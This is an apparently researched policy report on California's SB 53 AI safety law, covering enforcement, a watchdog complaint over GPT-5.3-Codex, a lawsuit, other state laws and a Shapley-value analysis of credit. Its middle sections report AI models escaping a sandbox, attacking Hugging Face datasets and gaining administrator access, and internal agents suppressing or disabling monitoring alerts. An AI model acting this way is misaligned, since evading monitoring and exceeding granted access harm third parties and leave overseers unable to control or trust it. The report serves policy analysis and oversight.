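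OpenAI's new framework covers the same four risks. Anthropic's December 2025 announcement of its compliance framework did not mention manipulation, but by July 2026 a summary on Anthropic's website listed it among the risks covered. The summary does not explain the change, but the European Code is the more likely reason for both additions, because SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation as such.

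Other parts of OpenAI's document clearly come from SB 53. The document repeats the law's figures for deaths and damage, and its definition of loss of control closely follows the law's wording on conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. The document also has rules that apply only in Europe, such as a duty to draw up a plan for correcting any failure to follow the Code.

Meta's revision is harder to attribute to Europe. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, and its new framework does not list manipulation among its catastrophic risks. Its promises about internal use and whistleblowers resemble SB 53 more closely, which makes Meta the best candidate for a company whose framework improved because of the California law. But Meta is subject to the European AI Act whether or not it signs the Code. It had also spent nine months rebuilding the technology behind its models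 before releasing Muse Spark, and might have rewritten its safety framework for the new model anyway.

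## Complaints, incidents and amendments in SB 53's first year

By early December 2026, eleven months after SB 53 took effect, California had not publicly sought a penalty under it. According to press reports, the year's best-known AI safety incident fell outside the law's reporting rules. When the state sued OpenAI over that incident, the Attorney General relied on older laws.

### What a violation can cost

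The statute, archived by AGORA, lets the Attorney General seek a penalty from a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report a critical safety incident or breaks its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on how serious it is. Only the Attorney General can bring such a case, so OES, which receives the incident reports, can't fine a company that fails to send one, and members of the public can't use SB 53 to sue over a broken framework. Safety employees who suffer retaliation for reporting a danger can go to court themselves. Frontier developers with $500 million or less in revenue must also report critical safety incidents, but SB 53 sets no fine for those that don't.

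The $1 million cap is low for companies of this size. It equals 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing that November, which means it took in about $1 million every eight minutes. If keeping a promise in its framework delayed a release and cost Anthropic even 1% of one day's revenue, the company would lose more than the maximum fine.

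SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations. If a company promised outside testing of every new model and then released five models without it, a court might count one violation or five, so the maximum penalty could be $1 million or $5 million. Neither amount would hurt the largest developers much. They may worry more that a court ruling against them would alarm customers and investors, or help people who sue them under other laws.

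### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of the law came within six weeks. In early February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had treated as reaching the "High" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework therefore required extra safeguards in case the model deceived its developers, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. The group alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

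The Midas Project reads the framework as requiring those safeguards whenever a model is rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI says the High rating must occur "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It gave this interpretation in the safety report it published with the model. OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the report was meant to clarify it.

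OpenAI also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy. The company relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment because it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

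OpenAI treated similar uncertainties about cybersecurity and autonomy differently. In its safety report, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold for cybersecurity, but it applied the associated safeguards anyway. It also had no definitive evidence about autonomy, but concluded that the model fell short. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy, even its own reading of the framework would have required the disputed safeguards.

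The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It has not announced a finding on the complaint since.

Unclear wording in a framework helps the company that wrote it. To win a case over GPT-5.3-Codex, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that the stricter reading was correct, or prove that the model had an ability OpenAI says it can't measure reliably. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks. It does tell courts to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which would help the state somewhat.

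SB 53's good-faith exception covers false statements but not the duty to comply, so OpenAI could have broken the law even if it honestly believed it was following its framework. The state might also argue that OpenAI's safety report changed the framework instead of clarifying it. If the change was material, OpenAI should have published and justified a modified framework.

The complaint was more serious than it would have been a year earlier, because it accused OpenAI of breaking a specific safety law. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". That statement would itself be a violation if it was false and OpenAI had no reasonable basis for it. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little.

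### Why OpenAI did not have to report the July incident

Hugging Face said the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's models reached five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or data, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). On July 21, OpenAI announced its part in the attack. Constantin, citing Politico, reported that the incident fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules.

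SB 53's duty to report to OES applies only to a "critical safety incident". An event qualifies if it meets any one of the definition's four parts.

| Part of the definition | How the July incident compares |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or injury | No reported injury, and no report that the attack reached a frontier model's weights |
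| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the listed dangers, but no one reported damage near $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its models, but no one reported an injury |
| A frontier model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

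The first three parts require serious consequences. A model could break into a bank and copy its customers' records without meeting any of them, as long as nobody was hurt and the losses stayed well below $1 billion.

The fourth part does not require anyone to be hurt. SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind OpenAI was running. OpenAI was measuring how good its models were at hacking, so the state could argue that the exclusion did not apply. The state would still have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI, rather than merely escaped without the company noticing, and that the deception demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company has to make these judgments itself when deciding whether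 to file a report.

A later disclosure may fit the fourth part better. In early October, OpenAI reported that AI agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). If they did so during ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. The public can't tell whether OpenAI reported this to OES, because the reports are confidential.

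OpenAI's safety staff could alert the state in some cases where the company had no duty to. SB 53's whistleblower protections apply to them if they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, even if no incident has met the law's definition.

A duty to report the July incident would have made little difference to the public, since OpenAI announced it anyway and a report to OES would have stayed confidential. Such a duty matters more for incidents that companies don't disclose. California later alleged in court that OpenAI had acknowledged losing control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, Xinhua reported. These figures come from one side in a lawsuit, and some of the incidents may have been minor, but officials can't judge how serious an incident was without some information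 about it.

### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On August 21 OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, which Constantin described as the first such request by a major AI laboratory. OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. It defined serious incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

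SB 53 already covers the internal use of some unreleased models. But the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a model partway through training may not count yet. OpenAI's proposal would cover such models. It would also have covered the Hugging Face attack, even though nobody was hurt.

OpenAI's proposed definition would still miss incidents inside a developer's own systems. California alleges that OpenAI's agents also compromised the company's internal infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. An agent that disables its monitoring might be as worrying as one that breaks into another company, but the definition would not cover it if it never threatened anyone else's data.

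An expert cited by Fortune (2026) thought OpenAI might want to prevent a catastrophe, but that tougher rules could also protect its lead by hindering competitors. The request came a month after OpenAI's models had attacked another company, and it could also help OpenAI show regulators and investors that it favoured safe development.

The attack explains only part of the change in OpenAI's position. On June 2 the company had published a plan to write the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws into federal law and then override the states (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). Under that plan, anything California added to SB 53 might end up in the national rules. OpenAI had also endorsed the Illinois bill, which was stricter than SB 53, before the attack became public.

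### The lawsuit and the laws it uses

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident while continuing to monitor the whole industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His office served an investigative subpoena on September 30 and sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16.

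The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The first bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the second deals with interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its precautions. OpenAI told Boone that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports since the incident and had strengthened its safeguards.

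These accusations resemble the conduct SB 53 prohibits, but the older laws are broader. SB 53 requires a company to follow its published framework, not every internal policy, and it bans false statements only about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework. If a company breaks its framework, SB 53 provides only for a fine, not the court orders that SB 1047 would have allowed. Under the older laws, Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return any money it obtained improperly and surrender any profits from the alleged violations.

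The fines in this lawsuit could be small. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and Bonta has sued two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be much higher if the court counted, for example, every customer OpenAI had misled. Either way, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company more.

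SB 53 may still have a role in the case. The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, so the state can use it to pursue violations of other statutes, and SB 53 expressly leaves existing remedies in place. SB 53's absence from the title page therefore doesn't show that Bonta thinks OpenAI complied with it. But California could have sued under the two laws listed there even if Newsom had vetoed SB 53.

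Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by supplying little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. SB 53 gives officials no general right to inspect a company's safety records, so it would not have solved this problem.

### New York's deadline and Illinois's audits

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the California, New York and Illinois laws together as laws that provide oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York and Illinois each went further than California in one important respect.

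New York's Legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. The act requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. This is shorter than SB 53's 15 days and matches the SB 1047 deadline that Anthropic had tried to relax. But CSIS found no whistleblower protections in the RAISE Act, and legislators removed its requirement for outside audits before Hochul signed it.

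Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, with its audit requirement intact. The law requires leading developers to have an independent auditor check every year whether they are following their own frameworks, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). It takes effect in January 2027, but the framework and audit duties do not start until 2028.

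Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill, and the trade associations NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress opposed it. The associations argued that audits were premature because the field had no certified auditors, agreed methods or settled safety standards. The NYU Stern Center answered that companies and auditors had until 2028 to prepare, and that a legal requirement would encourage people to develop the missing expertise. It added that an Illinois auditor only has to compare a company's conduct with its promises, without deciding whether the model is safe or the safeguards are good enough.

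The Illinois bill's audit requirement is the clearest case of legislators going beyond existing company practice, since regular independent audits of compliance were rare. It also complicates a pattern CSIS identified, in which the most demanding state proposals failed and modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. But two of the leading developers supported the bill, so the industry was not united against it.

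An audit could have helped in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute by providing an independent opinion on which reading of the framework was right and whether OpenAI had put the safeguards in place. With yearly audits, though, that opinion might have come months after the release. Audits also work poorly when a company promises very little. The NYU Stern Center gave the example of a framework that says the company "may also solicit external expert input", which an auditor can't meaningfully check. Illinois therefore gives companies the same reason as SB 53 does to avoid specific promises.

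### Verification in California

Legislators removed the audits from SB 53 before they passed it, and critics soon predicted that the state would struggle to check compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, and quoted Newsom's own verdict that the law "does a little, not enough". The group was campaigning against making SB 53 the national standard, but its prediction fits the public record of 2026, in which a watchdog group raised the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint and Hugging Face and OpenAI revealed the July incident.

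*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), written by Ziosi and twelve co-authors for the Carnegie Endowment, took a more favourable view. It called SB 53 "a critical first step" that would produce evidence for later laws, and said the approach gave government bodies the power to verify companies' claims. That description is generous, since the law does not require audits. The report also concluded that California needed a stronger system for evaluating models and had to ensure that government received enough information about serious incidents. Some of its contributors had a stake in the subject. Cuéllar, a co-author, had helped lead Newsom's expert group and is now at Anthropic. Another co-author has moved to OES, and one of the report's advisers has moved to OpenAI.

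California has begun to build an auditing system that developers do not have to use. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two new laws. SB 813 lets the state approve independent organisations to audit AI companies that volunteer. If someone later sues an audited company over harm, the audit counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case. The state must set criteria for approving auditors by May 2027. From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems to register and meet standards of independence.

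Newsom went further in an executive order on September 18, telling state agencies to speed up work on the audit laws and to recommend whether California should require independent verification, place auditors inside companies, require emergency shutdown mechanisms and widen incident reporting. The order reopened two ideas that California had rejected, SB 53's audits and SB 1047's shutdown requirement. The recommendations were due on November 16, but agencies had not published them when Moses wrote.

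Moses listed no amendment to SB 53. California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, so an amendment passed in 2027 would normally apply from 2028 unless two-thirds of legislators voted to make it take effect sooner. The Department of Technology's yearly review won't fix the incident definition, because it covers only which models and developers the law applies to.

### The threat of a federal override

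SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to restrict federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. CSIS reported that in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a light-touch national law to override state rules.

The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, took much of its content from the states. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's provisions on frontier models closely tracked SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The Institute for Law & AI described one section with reporting duties similar to California's and another that would set up independent audits under a federal agency. A federal law could therefore displace SB 53 and still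 require more of companies than SB 53 does.

Congress had not passed such a law by late November. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) said that members of the newly elected Congress wanted heavy regulation, but that any bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that favoured light regulation. Rubenstein (2026) argued in *The Myth of Inevitability* that states had a political opportunity, and a moral duty, to protect their residents unless Congress acted. If Congress did override the states, the Illinois audits could be cancelled before the first one took place, unless the federal law required its own audits.

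## Dividing the credit between firms, legislators and others

California now requires large AI developers by law to publish and follow a safety framework, and companies, legislators, campaigners and several governments can all claim some credit for this. They can claim it for four different contributions: inventing the practice, spreading it to more companies, keeping it in place under competitive pressure, and making it enforceable.

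### Four contributions

Companies did most of the work of inventing safety frameworks, although the idea came largely from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Legislators would probably have thought of requiring safety plans even without the companies' frameworks, because Wiener's SB 294 outlined something similar six days before Anthropic published its policy. But they would have had no working example. Anthropic discovered many of the ambiguities in its policy only when it applied the policy to a product launch, which is hard for anyone drafting a bill to do. SB 53 could not have influenced the first frameworks, since it became law about two years after they appeared. The prospect of some law may have influenced them, but the evidence is weak.

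Governments did most to spread the practice of publishing safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025) covers the frameworks of twelve companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the Seoul summit, so the pledge made there can account for at most nine. The governments at Seoul would have had few examples to show the other companies without those three. SB 53 probably did not change the number, because all twelve companies had at least a draft before the bill required one.

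SB 53 may still spread the practice. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* predicts that the law will work as a national standard, because most major AI companies operate in California and are unlikely to follow different safety practices in different states. It also suggests start-ups may adopt similar practices voluntarily once investors and customers expect them. METR still lists 01.AI and MiniMax as Seoul signatories without a framework, so neither effect is visible at those two companies yet.

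Credit for keeping the practice in place is harder to assign. Companies kept their frameworks through the year after the veto, when California did not require them, so most would probably still have had them in 2026 without SB 53. The European Code would have given them another reason to keep them. SB 53 mainly protects against a company later deciding that it would prefer to have no framework. No large developer is known to have tried to drop its framework, so there is no evidence yet of whether this protection works.

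Only legislators could give safety frameworks the force of law. If no company had written one, SB 53 could still have required developers to do so, but it sets no standard for the content, so developers might have promised very little in their first frameworks. Even the existing frameworks are hard to enforce. Stelling and colleagues found that vague commitments made it difficult to determine whether companies had kept them.

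Google's February 2026 update to the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model shows why it can be hard to tell whether a company has kept its safety commitments. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that, according to a Google spokesperson, Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model. Writing about a similar dispute, the outlet noted that no independent body can settle such questions before a release.

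### Why the but-for test can leave credit over

Lawyers usually decide whether someone caused a harm by asking whether it would have happened without that person's action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that this "but-for" test is appealing because people care whether an action made a difference. Applied to credit, the test credits each actor with whatever would not have happened without them.

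The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough. Suppose two people carelessly start separate fires, which merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, point out that the test clears both people, because each can truthfully say the house would have burned anyway. The same problem can arise with credit. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at roughly the same time. Neither gets any credit under the test, since the other would have invented it anyway.

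The same could happen with safety frameworks. If companies would have kept them without a law, and a law would have led companies to adopt them without the earlier policies, then neither the companies nor the legislators made a difference on this test. Yet the frameworks would exist, and both groups would have worked to bring them about.

Legal scholars have proposed counting something as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that would have been enough to produce the outcome. Each fire passes this test. But the test gives only a yes or no, so it can't divide the credit. Ferey and Dehez describe a bridge that collapses under a train and three extra weights. The heaviest weight would have been enough by itself, the two lighter ones only together. All three count as causes, although the heaviest seems to have contributed more.

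*Responsibility and blame* proposes measuring an actor's degree of responsibility by how many other things would have to change before that actor's choice became decisive. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter has a responsibility of one-sixth. If companies and legislators could each have secured the frameworks alone, one change would make either decisive, so each would get one-half. But this method doesn't consider that one actor's work might have been more likely to succeed than the other's.

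All these methods also require specifying what the world would have looked like without the actor. For Anthropic and OpenAI, a world in which they built the same models but published no frameworks is a more useful comparison than one in which they never existed, because without them there might have been fewer dangerous models and less need for frameworks.

### Sharing the credit by averaging

The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, divides a result among the actors who produced it. Each actor's share is the amount it adds when it joins, averaged over every possible order in which the actors could join one at a time.

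In an invented example, the result is the chance that the practice survives competition, which is 0.6 with the firms' own policies alone, 0.5 with the law alone, 0.9 with both and 0 with neither.

Under the but-for test, the firms get a credit of 0.4, because the chance would fall from 0.9 to 0.5 without their policies. The law gets 0.3, because the chance would fall to 0.6 without it. Together they get 0.7, which leaves 0.2 of the 0.9 unassigned.

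The Shapley calculation uses both orders of arrival.

| Order | Firms add | Law adds |
|---|---|---|
| Firms first, then the law | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Law first, then the firms | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average (Shapley credit) | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The two shares now add up to 0.9. The but-for credits left out the overlap of 0.2, which is the part of the result that either the policies or the law could have produced alone (0.6 + 0.5 − 0.9). The Shapley value splits this overlap equally between the two sides, so each gets 0.1 more than its but-for credit.

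The division of credit changes considerably if the firms adopted their policies only because they expected a law, since the chance with firms alone then falls from 0.6 to 0. It is also possible that legislators could not have written a workable law without the firms' example, in which case the chance with the law alone falls to 0. The table keeps the chance with both firms and a law at 0.9.

| Assumption | But-for credit: firms | But-for credit: law | Shapley credit: firms | Shapley credit: law |
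|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each could have worked alone | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Firms acted only because they expected a law | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| The law depended on the firms' example | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Each depended on the other | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

In the last three rows, the but-for credits add up to more than the 0.9 available, because the test gives both actors full credit for anything that needed both of them. The Shapley shares always add up to the total, but the method can't show which row is true. That depends on why the companies acted and where legislators got their ideas.

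The second row doesn't necessarily support crediting California either. If companies wrote their first frameworks because they expected a federal law, officials in Washington deserve the credit. The White House had promised legislation before Anthropic published its policy, so that promise is at least as plausible a prompt as Wiener's outline.

The shares also depend on how many actors are counted. If the Legislature and the governor are counted separately, and each could have blocked the law, the firms' share in the original example rises from 0.5 to about 0.53, even though nobody's conduct has changed. The Legislature and the governor get about 0.18 each. Sempere found a similar effect after dividing a government into ten agencies, all of which were necessary for a vaccination programme.

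Sempere expected the Shapley value's most controversial feature to be that it doesn't depend on the order in which parties act. Companies published frameworks first, but they get no extra credit for that under this method. Courts do sometimes consider order. For example, if one fire destroys a house before a second arrives, they blame only the person who started the first. For frameworks, it seems fair to judge the early years separately. Companies were already testing models under their frameworks in 2024 and 2025, and any safety that resulted can't be credited to SB 53, which wasn't yet in force.

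The but-for figure is still the better guide to some decisions. A legislator considering whether to repeal SB 53 should ask how much would be lost by repealing it now that the companies' policies exist. In the original example, that loss is 0.3. The law's Shapley credit of 0.4 is partly based on an imagined order in which the law came before the policies.

### The case for the companies

Companies devised the tests and thresholds, tried them on real models and published many of the results. The Legislature acknowledged this in its findings, and added thresholds to SB 53 after committee staff described them as ubiquitous in the industry. It also found, in the text archived by AGORA, that policymakers can "leverage industry expertise, and recognize leading safety practices". One could argue that SB 53 mainly gave official approval to work that companies had already done. Brookings came close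 to this view, writing that much of the law codified practices that major companies "already claim to follow", though the reports to the state were new.

One objection is that companies deserve less praise for managing dangers that their own products create. A chemical firm that installs a filter does something useful, but it earns less gratitude than a stranger who cleans the river. The comparison is imperfect because a cautious AI company may also influence rivals that would have built dangerous models anyway.

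The companies' roles also differed widely. Anthropic wrote the first framework and endorsed SB 53, while xAI finished its framework only after missing its own deadline. Giving the firms a single share of the credit would reward the companies that did least for the work of those that did most.

### The case for legislators

Legislators turned companies' safety promises into legal duties. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the act, explained why this might matter even to companies that already behave well. He imagined a company that spends six months on safety testing and loses customers to a rival that spends three. The first company cuts its own testing to three months, and the competition continues until both spend only one. A legal minimum would stop this by binding both companies.

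Bores compared the RAISE Act with New York's cybersecurity laws, which require companies to maintain reasonable protections for customer data and let the state sue those that don't. Those laws, Bores said, had "formalized what responsible companies already do", and Wall Street had not moved away. This is a good answer to the complaint that a law deserves no credit if it only requires existing practice. Bores was promoting a bill, however, and the argument fits SB 53 less well because SB 53 lets each company decide how much testing to promise, while the cybersecurity laws require security to be reasonable.

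Legislators may also deserve credit for anything companies did because they expected a law. The dates and public statements provide little evidence that California's bills prompted the first frameworks, but the case is stronger for some later changes, such as Meta's promises about internal use and whistleblowers.

In SB 53's last finding, the Legislature wrote that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care" in proportion to the risks they can foresee. The law does not directly require that care, so legislators were still relying on companies to supply much of the safety themselves.

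### The case that neither did it alone

Without enough help from company practice, legislators made the mistake of asking developers, in early drafts of SB 1047, to judge a model's dangers before training it. Company commitments were also weak without a law, because nobody could penalise the Seoul signatories that never produced the framework they had promised.

Enforceability depended on both firms and legislators. Firms can easily break a specific promise that no one can enforce, and a legal duty to follow a framework achieves little if the framework contains no specific commitments. This resembles the last row of the table, where firms and legislators share the credit equally. An equal split would give legislators too much credit for the invention of frameworks, which predated SB 1047, and both groups too much credit for the frameworks' spread, which owed more to the Seoul pledge.

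### Campaigners, experts and other governments

ARC has a strong claim to credit because it influenced both Anthropic's policy and SB 294. If neither the companies' policies nor the law could have existed without its idea, adding ARC to the original example as a third actor would give it about 0.48 of the 0.9, leaving about 0.23 for the firms and 0.18 for the law. If someone else would soon have had the same idea, ARC's share would fall towards zero. We can't tell from the record whether someone would have, because the earliest company policy and the earliest Californian bill both drew on ARC.

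ARC's testing team continued the work as METR. METR offers to help laboratories with their policies and has written example drafts, according to its *Published company policies*. It also compares companies' frameworks and keeps links to earlier versions. The comparisons probably helped turn a few companies' documents into a recognisable industry practice, though some of those companies might have written similar documents anyway through the Seoul process. METR stresses that each policy is unique and that some differ substantially from the rest.

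The sponsors, Encode and Economic Security California Action, contributed mainly by helping to get the framework duty into law, and they continued after the veto. By September 2025 more than 50 organisations supported SB 53, including trade unions and children's advocates, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Anthropic was the only major AI developer among them, so most of the visible support for making frameworks compulsory came from outside the industry. It is unclear how much difference the sponsors made, because Wiener had proposed compulsory safety plans in 2023 and might have tried again without their help.

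Newsom's working group gave SB 53 a basis that the governor himself had requested. SB 1047 had already contained a framework duty, so the group's influence is easier to see in the rules on incident reporting. The group recommended combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users, and the committee said that legislators had followed this advice when they let members of the public report incidents to OES. But legislators removed the independent audits, which would have reflected the group's emphasis on outside evaluation.

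The committee's analysis also says that SB 1047, the European AI Act and the working group's report inspired the bill's rules on which companies it covers, and it does not list company frameworks among those sources. SB 53 therefore did not simply copy the companies, although their frameworks had more influence on what the law requires companies to describe.

The British and South Korean governments have the best claim to credit for spreading safety frameworks, because most of the later ones appeared close to the deadline they set at Seoul. But the governments relied on companies that were willing to sign, and some companies had helped by already showing that a framework was possible.

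### Whether SB 53 prevents retreat

Anthropic has said that SB 53 keeps companies from quietly abandoning their transparency commitments. A company can still weaken its framework openly, by publishing the change and a justification.

Suppose again that a company's framework promises outside testing of every new model for biological risks, and that a rival is about to release a strong model. The company can't lawfully skip the tests while the promise is in place. But it could change the promise to testing "where appropriate", explain that it needs to keep up with competitors, and release its own model without the tests. SB 53 gives no official the power to reject that explanation.

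The public might also learn of the change only after the release. SB 53 allows 30 days to publish a material modification, so a company could change its framework on March 1, release the model on March 10 and publish the new version on March 31. The Attorney General could argue that the company still had to follow the version on its website, because the law requires it to comply with the framework it publishes. No court has decided this. The company would still have to publish a report on the model by March 10 describing how involved outside evaluators were, so attentive readers might notice that the tests were missing.

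The duty to give reasons has some force. If the company blamed a flaw in the tests when its real concern was losing customers, it might break the ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. To comply, it would have to give an honest reason or keep the promise. That may deter a company whose real reason would look bad, but it will do less to deter one willing to defend its decision publicly, as Anthropic did with version 3.0 of its voluntary policy. The law therefore adds most where a company would otherwise have weakened a promise without telling anyone.

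The law also hasn't stopped companies from rewriting their policies. METR's index lists four versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from September 2023 to the end of 2025, and five more in the first seven months of 2026. Many of the changes may have been small or may have strengthened the policy, so the count doesn't mean that the policy got weaker. Frequent revisions do make an archive useful, because SB 53 requires a company to publish its modified framework but not to keep the old one online for comparison.

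California law therefore provides only part of Bores's legal minimum. Both companies in that example would have to publish and follow a framework, but either could lawfully cut its testing from six months to one if it changed its framework first. The RAISE Act, as Bores described it, would also have barred a company from releasing a model that its own tests showed to be unreasonably dangerous, but SB 53 has no such ban.

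How much credit the law deserves for preventing retreat depends on what "the practice" means. If it means publishing some framework and following it, SB 53 protects it directly, and the original example's numbers are at least reasonable. If it means a particular promise, such as a commitment to pause, the law may add nothing. In the invented example, the promise would then have a 0.6 chance of surviving with or without the law, and both the but-for test and the Shapley value would credit the firms with 0.6 and the law with zero.
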